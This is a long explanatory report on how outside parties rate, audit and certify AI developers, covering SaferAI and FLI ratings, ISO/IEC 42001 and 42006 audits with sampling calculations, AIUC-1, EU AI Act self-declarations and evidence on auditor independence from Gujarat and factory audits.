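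The assessors rate each element from 1 to 5. In API's *Enhancing the Safety Mission of Pipelines Through Third-Party Assessment*, levels 1 to 3 run from "Planning" to "Conforming", level 4 is "Sustaining" and level 5 is "Improving". An operator that conforms to the standard can therefore still move up two levels. This is an advantage over a certificate, since a certified firm has less reason to keep improving. *API Recommend Practice 1173 Third-Party Assessment Program* bases the levels on both conformance and how effectively the operator has put its system into practice. The assessors observe fieldwork, hold daily debriefings, and finish with a report on what works well and how crews apply the procedures. For D, the equivalent of observing fieldwork would be to sit beside an engineer during a hacking test.

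Operators face little outside pressure to take part. The federal pipeline regulator had a representative in the group that drafted the standard, but Pipeline & Gas Journal (2015) reported that the regulator did not plan to make it compulsory. API also wrote the standard that its programme assesses, so its assessors, though independent of the operator, are less clearly independent of the industry.

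### A maturity model for AI risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which groups a firm's tasks under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Evolving AI Risk Management* turns the framework into a maturity model, to help firms that have adopted ethical principles for AI but done little to act on them. D's promise would involve all four functions. D governs by naming a manager who can refuse access, maps by recognising that a new model might attack D's network, measures by running the hacking test, and manages by acting on the score. A rating for each function would show whether D measures well but then ignores the results, which a single rating for "AI safety" could easily hide.

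Maturity models can turn into certification schemes. NIST worked with the US Department of Defense on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which attaches certificates to levels of maturity. If a developer agrees to an informal rating today, customers may later demand a certain level, which would give the developer more incentive to inflate its scores.

### AA1000 and adherence to principles

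The AA1000 standards come from sustainability reporting and assess adherence to principles without putting firms on a maturity scale. The four principles are that a firm should give the people it affects a say (inclusivity), identify the issues that matter most (materiality), act on those issues openly (responsiveness), and monitor its effects on the world and answer for them (impact). AccountAbility's *Standards* describes the series, which also includes a standard for consulting stakeholders and one for assurance. Assurance providers need a licence from AccountAbility to issue statements under the assurance standard.

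A firm chooses between two types of assurance. In Type 1, the provider assesses how far the firm adheres to the four principles. In Type 2, the provider also checks whether particular information in the firm's report is reliable. A Type 1 provider might ask whether D had ever consulted the hospitals and banks whose networks its models could attack. A Type 2 provider could also check D's published claim that it had tested all 12 of its new models.

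The firm also chooses a level of assurance, moderate or high. High assurance requires more evidence and leaves a smaller risk that the provider's conclusion is wrong. The level doesn't measure how well the firm performs, so D could receive a high-assurance statement that it ignores the hospitals. Customers who see "high" on D's website may well mistake it for a good rating.

### SaferAI's evaluation of safety frameworks

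SaferAI has rated AI developers in far more detail than most other raters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies that had published a safety framework, as they had promised to do at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Six others made the same promise but published nothing, so they were not scored.

The evaluation has four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers finding known and unknown dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk, who checks them and what the company tells the public. The dimensions contain 65 criteria, each with a checklist and a weight. Most of the criteria come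 from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no AI developer could be expected to meet that standard yet.

Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. A company scores lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". Some criteria offer two routes to the same goal, and only the company's better score counts. For example, a company that does not evaluate its models thoroughly itself can still get full marks if it brings in outsiders who do.

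| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
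| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| **Median** | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

A company that copied the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%. (The paper also gives 51%, because one table lists the best achievable score for risk analysis as 28% and another as 39%. The 28% looks like a mistake, since it is OpenAI's own score and other companies did better than OpenAI on some of those criteria.) Companies could therefore close much of their shortfall by adopting what competitors have already written down, especially in governance, where copying the best provisions would give a score of 75%. In risk analysis, even the best provisions are weak, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

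It is hard to tell how closely the raters agreed. One researcher gave the first scores in three dimensions and another gave them in governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues give no statistic for agreement when describing this process, and a meaningful one would have required raters who had not seen each other's scores. They do provide the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so a company can contest any of them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The framework may deserve that rank, but G42 had help from people who knew what would score well under the criteria.

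Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the assessment, and the team scored them again. xAI had dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had previously said it would update its safety cases, but now said it "may" do so if necessary. Both companies lost points. Prompt re-rating can thus reveal dropped or weakened commitments that a company has not announced. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its 34% score is for a policy that no longer applies.

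### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on much more than their frameworks. Its 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, cover topics such as test results, harm that has already happened and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, using absolute standards rather than ranking the companies against each other. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score for a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

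| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
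| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some of these letter grades depend on small differences in score. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, though the text of the Index gives it a C+ in one place. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but the drop does not necessarily mean that it became less safe, because the institute has since added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and the panel has gained a member.

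Under a minimum rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, because their weakest domain is existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI. The other six developers would all get an F. These grades would show clearly that no developer has a good plan for keeping that control, but they would no longer distinguish Meta from Mistral.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the reviewers agreed. Comments in the Index show at least one split, over companies that had published little about their governance. Some reviewers found hardly anything to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Mistral disputes its last place and told the news agency AFP that the Index does not suit how it develops models, which it releases for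 anyone to download and modify (carried by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

The two ratings rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each rating covers. Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, while broader ratings also count factors such as published research and model documentation. Both ratings place Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they are not fully independent, because the Index's domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

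### What public documents cannot show

SaferAI scores developers on what they promise, so a company with good safety practices and a thin framework scores low, while one with a strong framework scores high even if it does little. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation that its own framework had promised. SaferAI's scores also measure whether a framework contains a process but don't measure the quality of that process, so a developer could earn points for a capability threshold that it had set far too high.

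The Index goes further by using benchmark results, lawsuits and press investigations as evidence of what companies have done. Still, the institute has to assume official reports are true, and it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It does not try to rate how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

Both methods would probably miss that Developer D skips the test. SaferAI would give D credit for the firm, specific promise in its framework. The Index might detect the skipped test if D admitted it in the survey or an employee told a journalist. The same gap exists for real companies. Only OpenAI disclosed how external testing of its models relates to its own staff's use of them, and it indicated that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

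## Auditing a developer for a certificate

A certification auditor has a better chance of discovering that D skips its hacking test, because D has to let the auditor inspect its records and sites and interview its staff. Whether the auditor discovers it depends on what D includes in the audit's scope, how many records the auditor examines and how long the audit lasts.

Two standards govern how certification bodies do this work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (NABCB, 2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces the requirements of both.

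### Scope and internal audit

D's application has to state the scope it wants, list its sites and outsourced processes, and disclose whether a consultant helped with the management system. Suppose D proposes "AI products supplied to customers". That scope leaves out the models that D's own staff use, which are the ones D's promise is about. The certification body would have grounds to object, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Most customer products start out as internal models, so a determined auditor could insist on covering that stage. It would be harder to insist on covering a research model that D never intends to sell.

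D must also declare its role for the AI systems in the scope. Schellman lists three roles for which a firm can get a certificate: AI producer, AI provider and AI customer. D probably has more than one, since it both trains models and uses them.

The certification body may visit only some of D's three sites if all three do the same work and it can justify its choice in writing. If one site trains models and another handles customer support, the body must visit both.

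ISO/IEC 42001 requires D to audit itself before the outside auditors arrive. D can use its own staff or hire another firm, but not its certification body. Internal auditors have time to go through every model record, and the outside auditors will read their findings. The outside auditors should be suspicious if D's internal audits never find a problem.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors read D's AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, work out how the system is supposed to operate, and judge whether D is ready for stage 2. They also warn D about anything that could become a nonconformity. For example, if D promised testing before use but its procedure lets staff use a model "once testing is under way", the auditors should notice the conflict at this stage.

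D may not want to show its test results, since a log of successful attacks would help an attacker. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ask before the audit what D will withhold, and to decide whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until D arranges access.

One explicit aim of stage 2 is to confirm that D follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. The auditors interview people, watch them work and examine records. D's promise therefore falls within the audit once D has written it into a procedure. If the promise appears only in the safety framework on D's website, D could argue that it is outside the audit.

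D normally has notice of the audit. The certification body agrees the dates with D, names the auditors early enough for D to object to them, and normally lets D provide a guide to accompany each auditor. The notice gives D time to fill gaps in its documents. D could write a missing procedure in a week, but it couldn't change the dates on which employees first logged in to a model without committing fraud.

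If the auditors come across an immediate and serious danger, such as an untested model attacking another company's network, they must report it to D and, if possible, to the certification body. Confidentiality rules would normally prevent them from telling anyone else without D's written consent, unless the law required it.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything. Suppose D has 60 model records, 3 of which lack the promised test, and the auditor draws 10 at random. The auditor leaves 50 records unopened, so the chance that the first faulty record is among them is 50/60. If it is, the chance for the second is 49/59, and then 48/58 for the third. The chance of missing all three is

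50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 ≈ 0.57.

An honest and competent auditor is therefore more likely than not to see ten perfect records. A sample of 20 would lower the chance of missing all three to 29%, and the auditor would need 38 to get it below 5%. Small samples are much better at detecting widespread neglect. If 12 of the 60 models lacked the test, an auditor who sampled ten would miss them all only about 9% of the time. But the auditor would miss a single untested model, perhaps one that D rushed out to match a competitor, 83% of the time.

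Repeated audits are more likely to catch missing tests. If D adds 60 records every year, 3 of them missing a test, and auditors draw 10 records in each of three yearly audits, the chance that they never see a missing test falls to 19%. But the later audits are shorter, and if the auditors drew only 4 records in each of the last two, the chance would be 38%.

These figures hold only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list. If D takes the list from its test log, it will contain only models that D tested, and no sample of any size will reveal a missing test. The auditor should instead start from the access system, which shows every model that staff have used. Since the test dates and first logins are both electronic, a short script could compare them for all 60 models. This would remove the sampling problem for the hacking test, but not for controls whose evidence is interviews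 and meeting minutes.

The auditors have to tell D, at the closing meeting and again in their report, that they worked from a sample. The certificate does not have to mention this, so a customer who sees only the certificate may assume that the auditors checked everything.

### From a nonconformity to renewal

If the auditor does draw one of the three faulty records, they have to record a nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence, and may not downgrade it to an "opportunity for improvement". They also may not suggest the cause or the remedy. D has to analyse the cause, which should reveal the other two missing tests, and then propose a correction and a corrective action. Testing the three models would be a correction, while changing the access system to block untested models would be a corrective action, because it would keep the failure from recurring.

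When D can receive its certificate depends partly on whether the auditor classes the nonconformity as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, it is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The certification body must then verify that D has dealt with the problem before granting the certificate, and must repeat stage 2 if it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2. If the nonconformity is minor, the certification body only has to accept D's plan for dealing with it, so D could receive its certificate before it has fixed anything. The definition leaves room for disagreement about which class applies. D might argue that one missing test in a sample of ten is a slip, and the auditor might reply that the test is D's main control against a serious danger.

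Somebody who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. This gives some protection against auditors who have become too friendly with D's staff, but this person relies mostly on what the auditors wrote. The certificate shows the scope, the standard and the dates. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it also shows the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. Outsiders can normally ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers. The audit report, which lists any nonconformities, stays confidential unless D releases it.

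D's certificate lasts for three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, with the first within 12 months of its decision to certify. Each audit can cover only part of the system, but it must include D's internal audits, earlier nonconformities, complaints and changes. D must also report major changes without delay, such as a new owner or the departure of key technical staff, and the certification body can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. Even so, D could put dozens of models into use between yearly visits.

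In the third year, the certification body audits the whole system again. If D has not corrected a major nonconformity by the expiry date, the certificate lapses, but the certification body can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The additions in ISO/IEC 42006 mostly concern who may audit an AI management system, what auditors must examine and how long they must spend. Japan adopted the text without technical changes in August 2026 as JSA's *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026). Europe may follow, since the public comment period on CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) ended in October.

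Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of training and recent auditing experience. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. One year of work with AI does little to prepare an auditor to judge a hacking test. The team can bring in a technical expert, who may advise but not act as an auditor. The certification body decides which expertise each audit needs, so D's auditors will probably understand hacking only if the body requires it.

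The standard also allows for the shortage of experienced AI auditors. To lead a team, an auditor normally needs to have taken part in at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027, three information security audits are enough.

The auditors also have to make sure that D has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. This gives them somewhat more room to question why D has no hacking test, though they still start from D's own view of the risk.

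Another provision covers AI systems with high-risk or sensitive uses. The draft of the Japanese edition, JSA's *JIS Q42006*, contains it in full. The certification body and the firm must agree on surveillance beyond the yearly visit, and they can choose measurements whose changes may prompt an extra audit. If the provision applied to D, a model's hacking score would be a good choice, because a sudden jump could bring the auditors back when the danger had grown, before the next yearly visit.

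### How many days D's audit would take

ISO/IEC 42006 sets the starting point for the length of an audit in a table. An auditor-day is eight hours of one auditor's work, and the headcount includes everybody under the firm's control who takes part in the life cycle of its AI systems. Four of the table's rows show the pattern:

| People in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI provider or user | Several roles |
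|---|---|---|---|
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |
| 626–875 | 17.5 days | 11.5 days | 23.5 days |
| 2,676–3,450 | 23 days | 15.5 days | 30.5 days |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 days | 18.5 days | 37.5 days |

Audit time rises much more slowly than headcount. A producer with 10,000 people gets little more than twice as many audit days as one with 150.

If D has several roles and all 3,000 of its staff count, the starting point is 30.5 days. If only 800 of them are counted as working on AI, it is 23.5 days, so D can save money by defining the life cycle narrowly. Firms may get conflicting advice about whom to count. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, includes third-party vendors, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 counts contract staff but excludes external service providers.

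The certification body then has to adjust the time for the complexity of the system. One worked method in the standard adds a day for each regulatory framework after the first, one or two days for each AI system after the fifth, and a tenth of a day for each control beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, up to two days in total for the controls. Suppose D operates under three regulatory frameworks, has eight AI systems and has added ten controls of its own, including the hacking test. The method then adds 6 to 9 days, for a total of about 38.

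D and its certification body have a lot of freedom in how they apply the method. If they counted each of D's 60 models as a separate AI system, the models alone would add between 55 and 110 days. The standard also includes another method, which adjusts the starting point by a percentage, from a 30% cut for a simple case to a doubling for a complex one.

Auditors should normally spend at least 70% of the 38 days, or about 27, on the audit itself, on site or remotely, and the rest on planning and writing the report. D has 48 controls if it uses all 38 in Annex A and its own ten. Even if the auditors ignored everything else in ISO/IEC 42001, they would have little more than half a day for each control. That is enough to compare test dates with logins, but probably not to find out whether the hacking test is any good.

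Each yearly surveillance audit should take about a third of the initial audit time, or 13 days for D, and the renewal audit at least two thirds, or 25 days. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives two to five days or more for a surveillance audit, so most firms with certificates are evidently much smaller than D.

### The certificates that AI developers hold

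The think tank CEPA lists AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations, so a customer cannot assume that any particular product or research group is covered.

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received its certificate from Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. The announcement describes the subject of the certificate only as "our AI management system". It does not specify whether the scope covers how Anthropic trains models, how its own staff use them, or frontier risks such as help with hacking or biological weapons. It mentions Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as existing work that the certificate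 builds on, but this does not mean that Schellman audited the company against the policy.

Anthropic makes its certificate available through its Trust Center, and the scope on the certificate matters more than the announcement. A customer of any of these companies should check whether the scope includes training and internal use, which sites it covers, and whether the statement of applicability contains a control for dangerous capabilities. The date also matters, because Anthropic obtained its certificate six months before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for auditors' experience and audit time. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate is due for renewal around the beginning of 2028.

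Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" of a comprehensive framework for managing risk, and listed rigorous testing as part of it. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for testing, but not that the tests are rigorous, because the auditors do not test the models themselves.

For the same reason, as CEPA points out, a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every certificate must state that it does not authorise the firm to label products, processes or services. D could therefore advertise a certified management system, but not a certified model. A certification audit is also not an audit of legal compliance, as NABCB's checklist notes.

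### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 certificate covers more than a management system, because the assessment includes tests of the product. It is for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The certificate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also offers insurance for agents. Its criteria fall under six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

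According to Schellman (2026), AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while Schellman, as an authorised auditor, collects evidence and writes a detailed report. The tests use thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, and AIUC repeats them every quarter. An agent can change a lot within a year, so quarterly tests suit it better than the yearly visits for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But AIUC both tests the agent and decides whether it passes, whereas ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the people who decide to be different from the auditors.

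The accounting firm KPMG (2026) obtained an AIUC-1 certificate in August 2026 for aIQ Capture, an agent platform it had built. The certificate covers only this platform, which went through more than 900 technical tests covering invented facts, unsafe content, conversations about high-risk subjects, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. KPMG also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman, which earns money from both certificates, recommends combining them.

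These tests mainly show how an agent behaves when a customer uses it or an attacker tries to manipulate it. D's hacking test is meant to show what a model can do when someone wants to use it for an attack. An agent that refuses to write malicious code could do well in the first kind of test even if the underlying model were very good at hacking. The timing also differs. If D's staff used a new model for two months before D built a product on it, an AIUC-1 certificate for the product would be no evidence that D had kept its promise.

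### Declarations under the EU AI Act

In most cases, a company issues its own declaration of conformity under the European Union's AI Act, though the declaration can look like a certificate. If D sold software in the EU that selects job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk, D would generally check the software against the Act's requirements itself and sign a declaration that the software met them. D would be legally responsible for the declaration, but no outside auditor would have to agree with it first. For some systems, including certain biometric ones, an outside body may have to take part.

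The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply to the particular system, so a certificate for D's management system would not show that D had met them. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) makes this point about ISO/IEC 42001.

Autischer and colleagues also tried self-assessment on a system that recognises emotions in faces, which they rebuilt from one used in an art installation. They worked through an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and improved the system as they went. Technical tests revealed reliability problems that a review of documents alone could have missed. The improved system met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two of the catalogue's six dimensions that they examined.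 However, the same team built the system, chose what to examine and decided that it had passed. They concluded that such an assessment cannot replace legal conformity.

A company can make its declaration easier to defend by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has recognised for this purpose. The authorities then presume that the company meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. CEPA reports that the European standards bodies published the first standard for the AI Act in July 2026, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, but following it creates this presumption only once the Commission has recognised it. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

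## Choosing, paying and checking the assessor

An outside assessor should judge D more strictly than D judges itself, but in most schemes D chooses the assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it. Suppose an auditor finds that D gave staff access to three models before the models' hacking tests. If the auditor reports this, D may switch to a competitor that would have checked fewer files. The risk of losing D's business can affect the result even without a bribe. The auditor can draw a smaller sample, accept an engineer's explanation too readily or class a nonconformity as minor, and honestly believe each decision was reasonable. Leniency may also attract other developers who hear about it.

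A paid rater has the same incentive and can often act on it more easily, since it is hard to prove that a score of 4 should have been a 3. Many credit rating agencies, for example, take fees from the companies they rate. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

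Even an assessor that charges nothing can depend on the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to get access to its next model, which may pressure them to soften their findings. Raters who use only public documents avoid this pressure but have much less information.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

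On paper, the scheme already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Yet plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to act on, and plant owners sued unsuccessfully to end the audits because the regulator ignored the reports.

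The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. By random draw, 233 of them entered a reformed scheme and 240 stayed in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept this auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
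3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

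Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the ordinary scheme, so the researchers could compare reported with measured pollution in both groups. In the ordinary scheme, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges measured only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

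The reform reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both schemes in the same year reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed scheme placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

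The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants probably responded most to accurate reports because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

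The researchers introduced the reform's parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee and still report inaccurately without back-checks, and could still win customers by being lenient if they were not randomly assigned. The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary scheme, and is between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

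In a back-check of D, a second tester would repeat the hacking test on a few randomly chosen models. D would have to keep the models and record the settings, but the results could be compared almost as directly as in Gujarat. Many other requirements can't be measured this way. For example, if two auditors disagreed about whether D's managers take warnings seriously, the second audit wouldn't show which of them was right.

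### Which auditors find more violations

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied audits closer to D's, since the auditors looked at working hours, pay, child labour and fire exits as well as documents. Their data cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. The factories supplied brands that had set codes of conduct for them. Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

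| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Each further training course that the team's best-trained auditor had taken | 2% more |
| An auditor had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
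| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Teams also recorded more violations when their auditors had been at the company longer, though each additional year made less difference. Nobody measured the factories' true condition, so a team that recorded more violations may have been more thorough or only stricter. But the company assigned auditors mostly by language and availability, so the better-trained teams are unlikely to have been sent to worse factories.

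Payment seems to matter much less here than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the factory could not easily shop around even when it paid, because the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. It may therefore matter more who chooses the auditor than who pays. If D's largest customers agreed on an auditor and D paid the bill, D would have less influence than if it chose the auditor itself. (The two studies measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.)

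The results also give customers a reason to ask about the individual auditors, besides asking for a well-known firm. Managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that clients could influence who was on the audit team but very rarely tried to. D's customers could ask how much training the auditors had in testing models for hacking ability, and how many of them had audited D before.

### The allegations against Delve

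In the technology industry, a third company often acts as an intermediary between a firm and its auditor. One example is Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing security audits. Its packages covered certificates for ISO 27001, the standard for information security management, and SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over customer data. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver, in *Delve*, accused the start-up of inventing evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that approved whatever they received.

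Development Corporate, a consultancy, makes the most specific claim, that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors and meaningless sentences. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributes the similarities to standard templates and denies that it generates reports. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive called the allegations falsified. Templates could explain much of the shared wording, including the errors, but not the invented evidence that DeepDelver alleges. The allegations remain disputed, and they concern security and privacy, not dangerous capabilities.

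Delve's customers include AI companies. Inc. names Wispr Flow, 11x and Lovable as clients that were moving to other providers, though Lovable has stated that it is not a Delve customer. The compliance vendor Captain Compliance reports in *The Delve Scandal* that some customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages of several certificates and reports, far less than specialist auditors charge. A low price alone doesn't prove there is a problem, since software can make an audit cheaper, but low prices were the first sign of trouble in Gujarat, where plants paid less than the measurements cost.

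If the allegations are true, the customers may have been victims as well as beneficiaries. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones that face liability. The case also suggests that a buyer should ask who found the auditor. An audit firm that gets dozens of clients from one software company has reason to please that company, even if the firm doesn't depend on any single client.

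### What the proposed safeguards can do

Accreditation keeps out assessors who lack basic competence and lets a higher body exclude bad ones. The Gujarat auditors all had certificates, so this power achieves little unless someone checks assessors' work. It is also hard to decide how demanding accreditation should be. The CDEI warned that a "race to the bottom" between certifiers could undermine trust even in good certificates, but that overly strict requirements would keep out start-ups with better methods. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for fields such as cybersecurity, and would let unaccredited people do limited technical work. That would help with D's hacking test, since the best testers may never have worked as auditors.

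The accrediting body can have its own interests. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, accredits the auditors of its own standard. Strict auditors could slow the spread of the certificate, which gives AIUC a reason to tolerate lenient ones. But AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it could lose money if an auditor overlooked a serious fault.

Rotation brings in people who are not yet used to D's explanations. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, and their figure of 4% suggests a real but modest benefit. Changing the whole firm every three years did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, because each plant could choose another lenient firm. A new team may also need weeks to understand how D trains and stores its models. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors of complex firms might stay longer than a year, provided that someone other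 than the firm assigns them.

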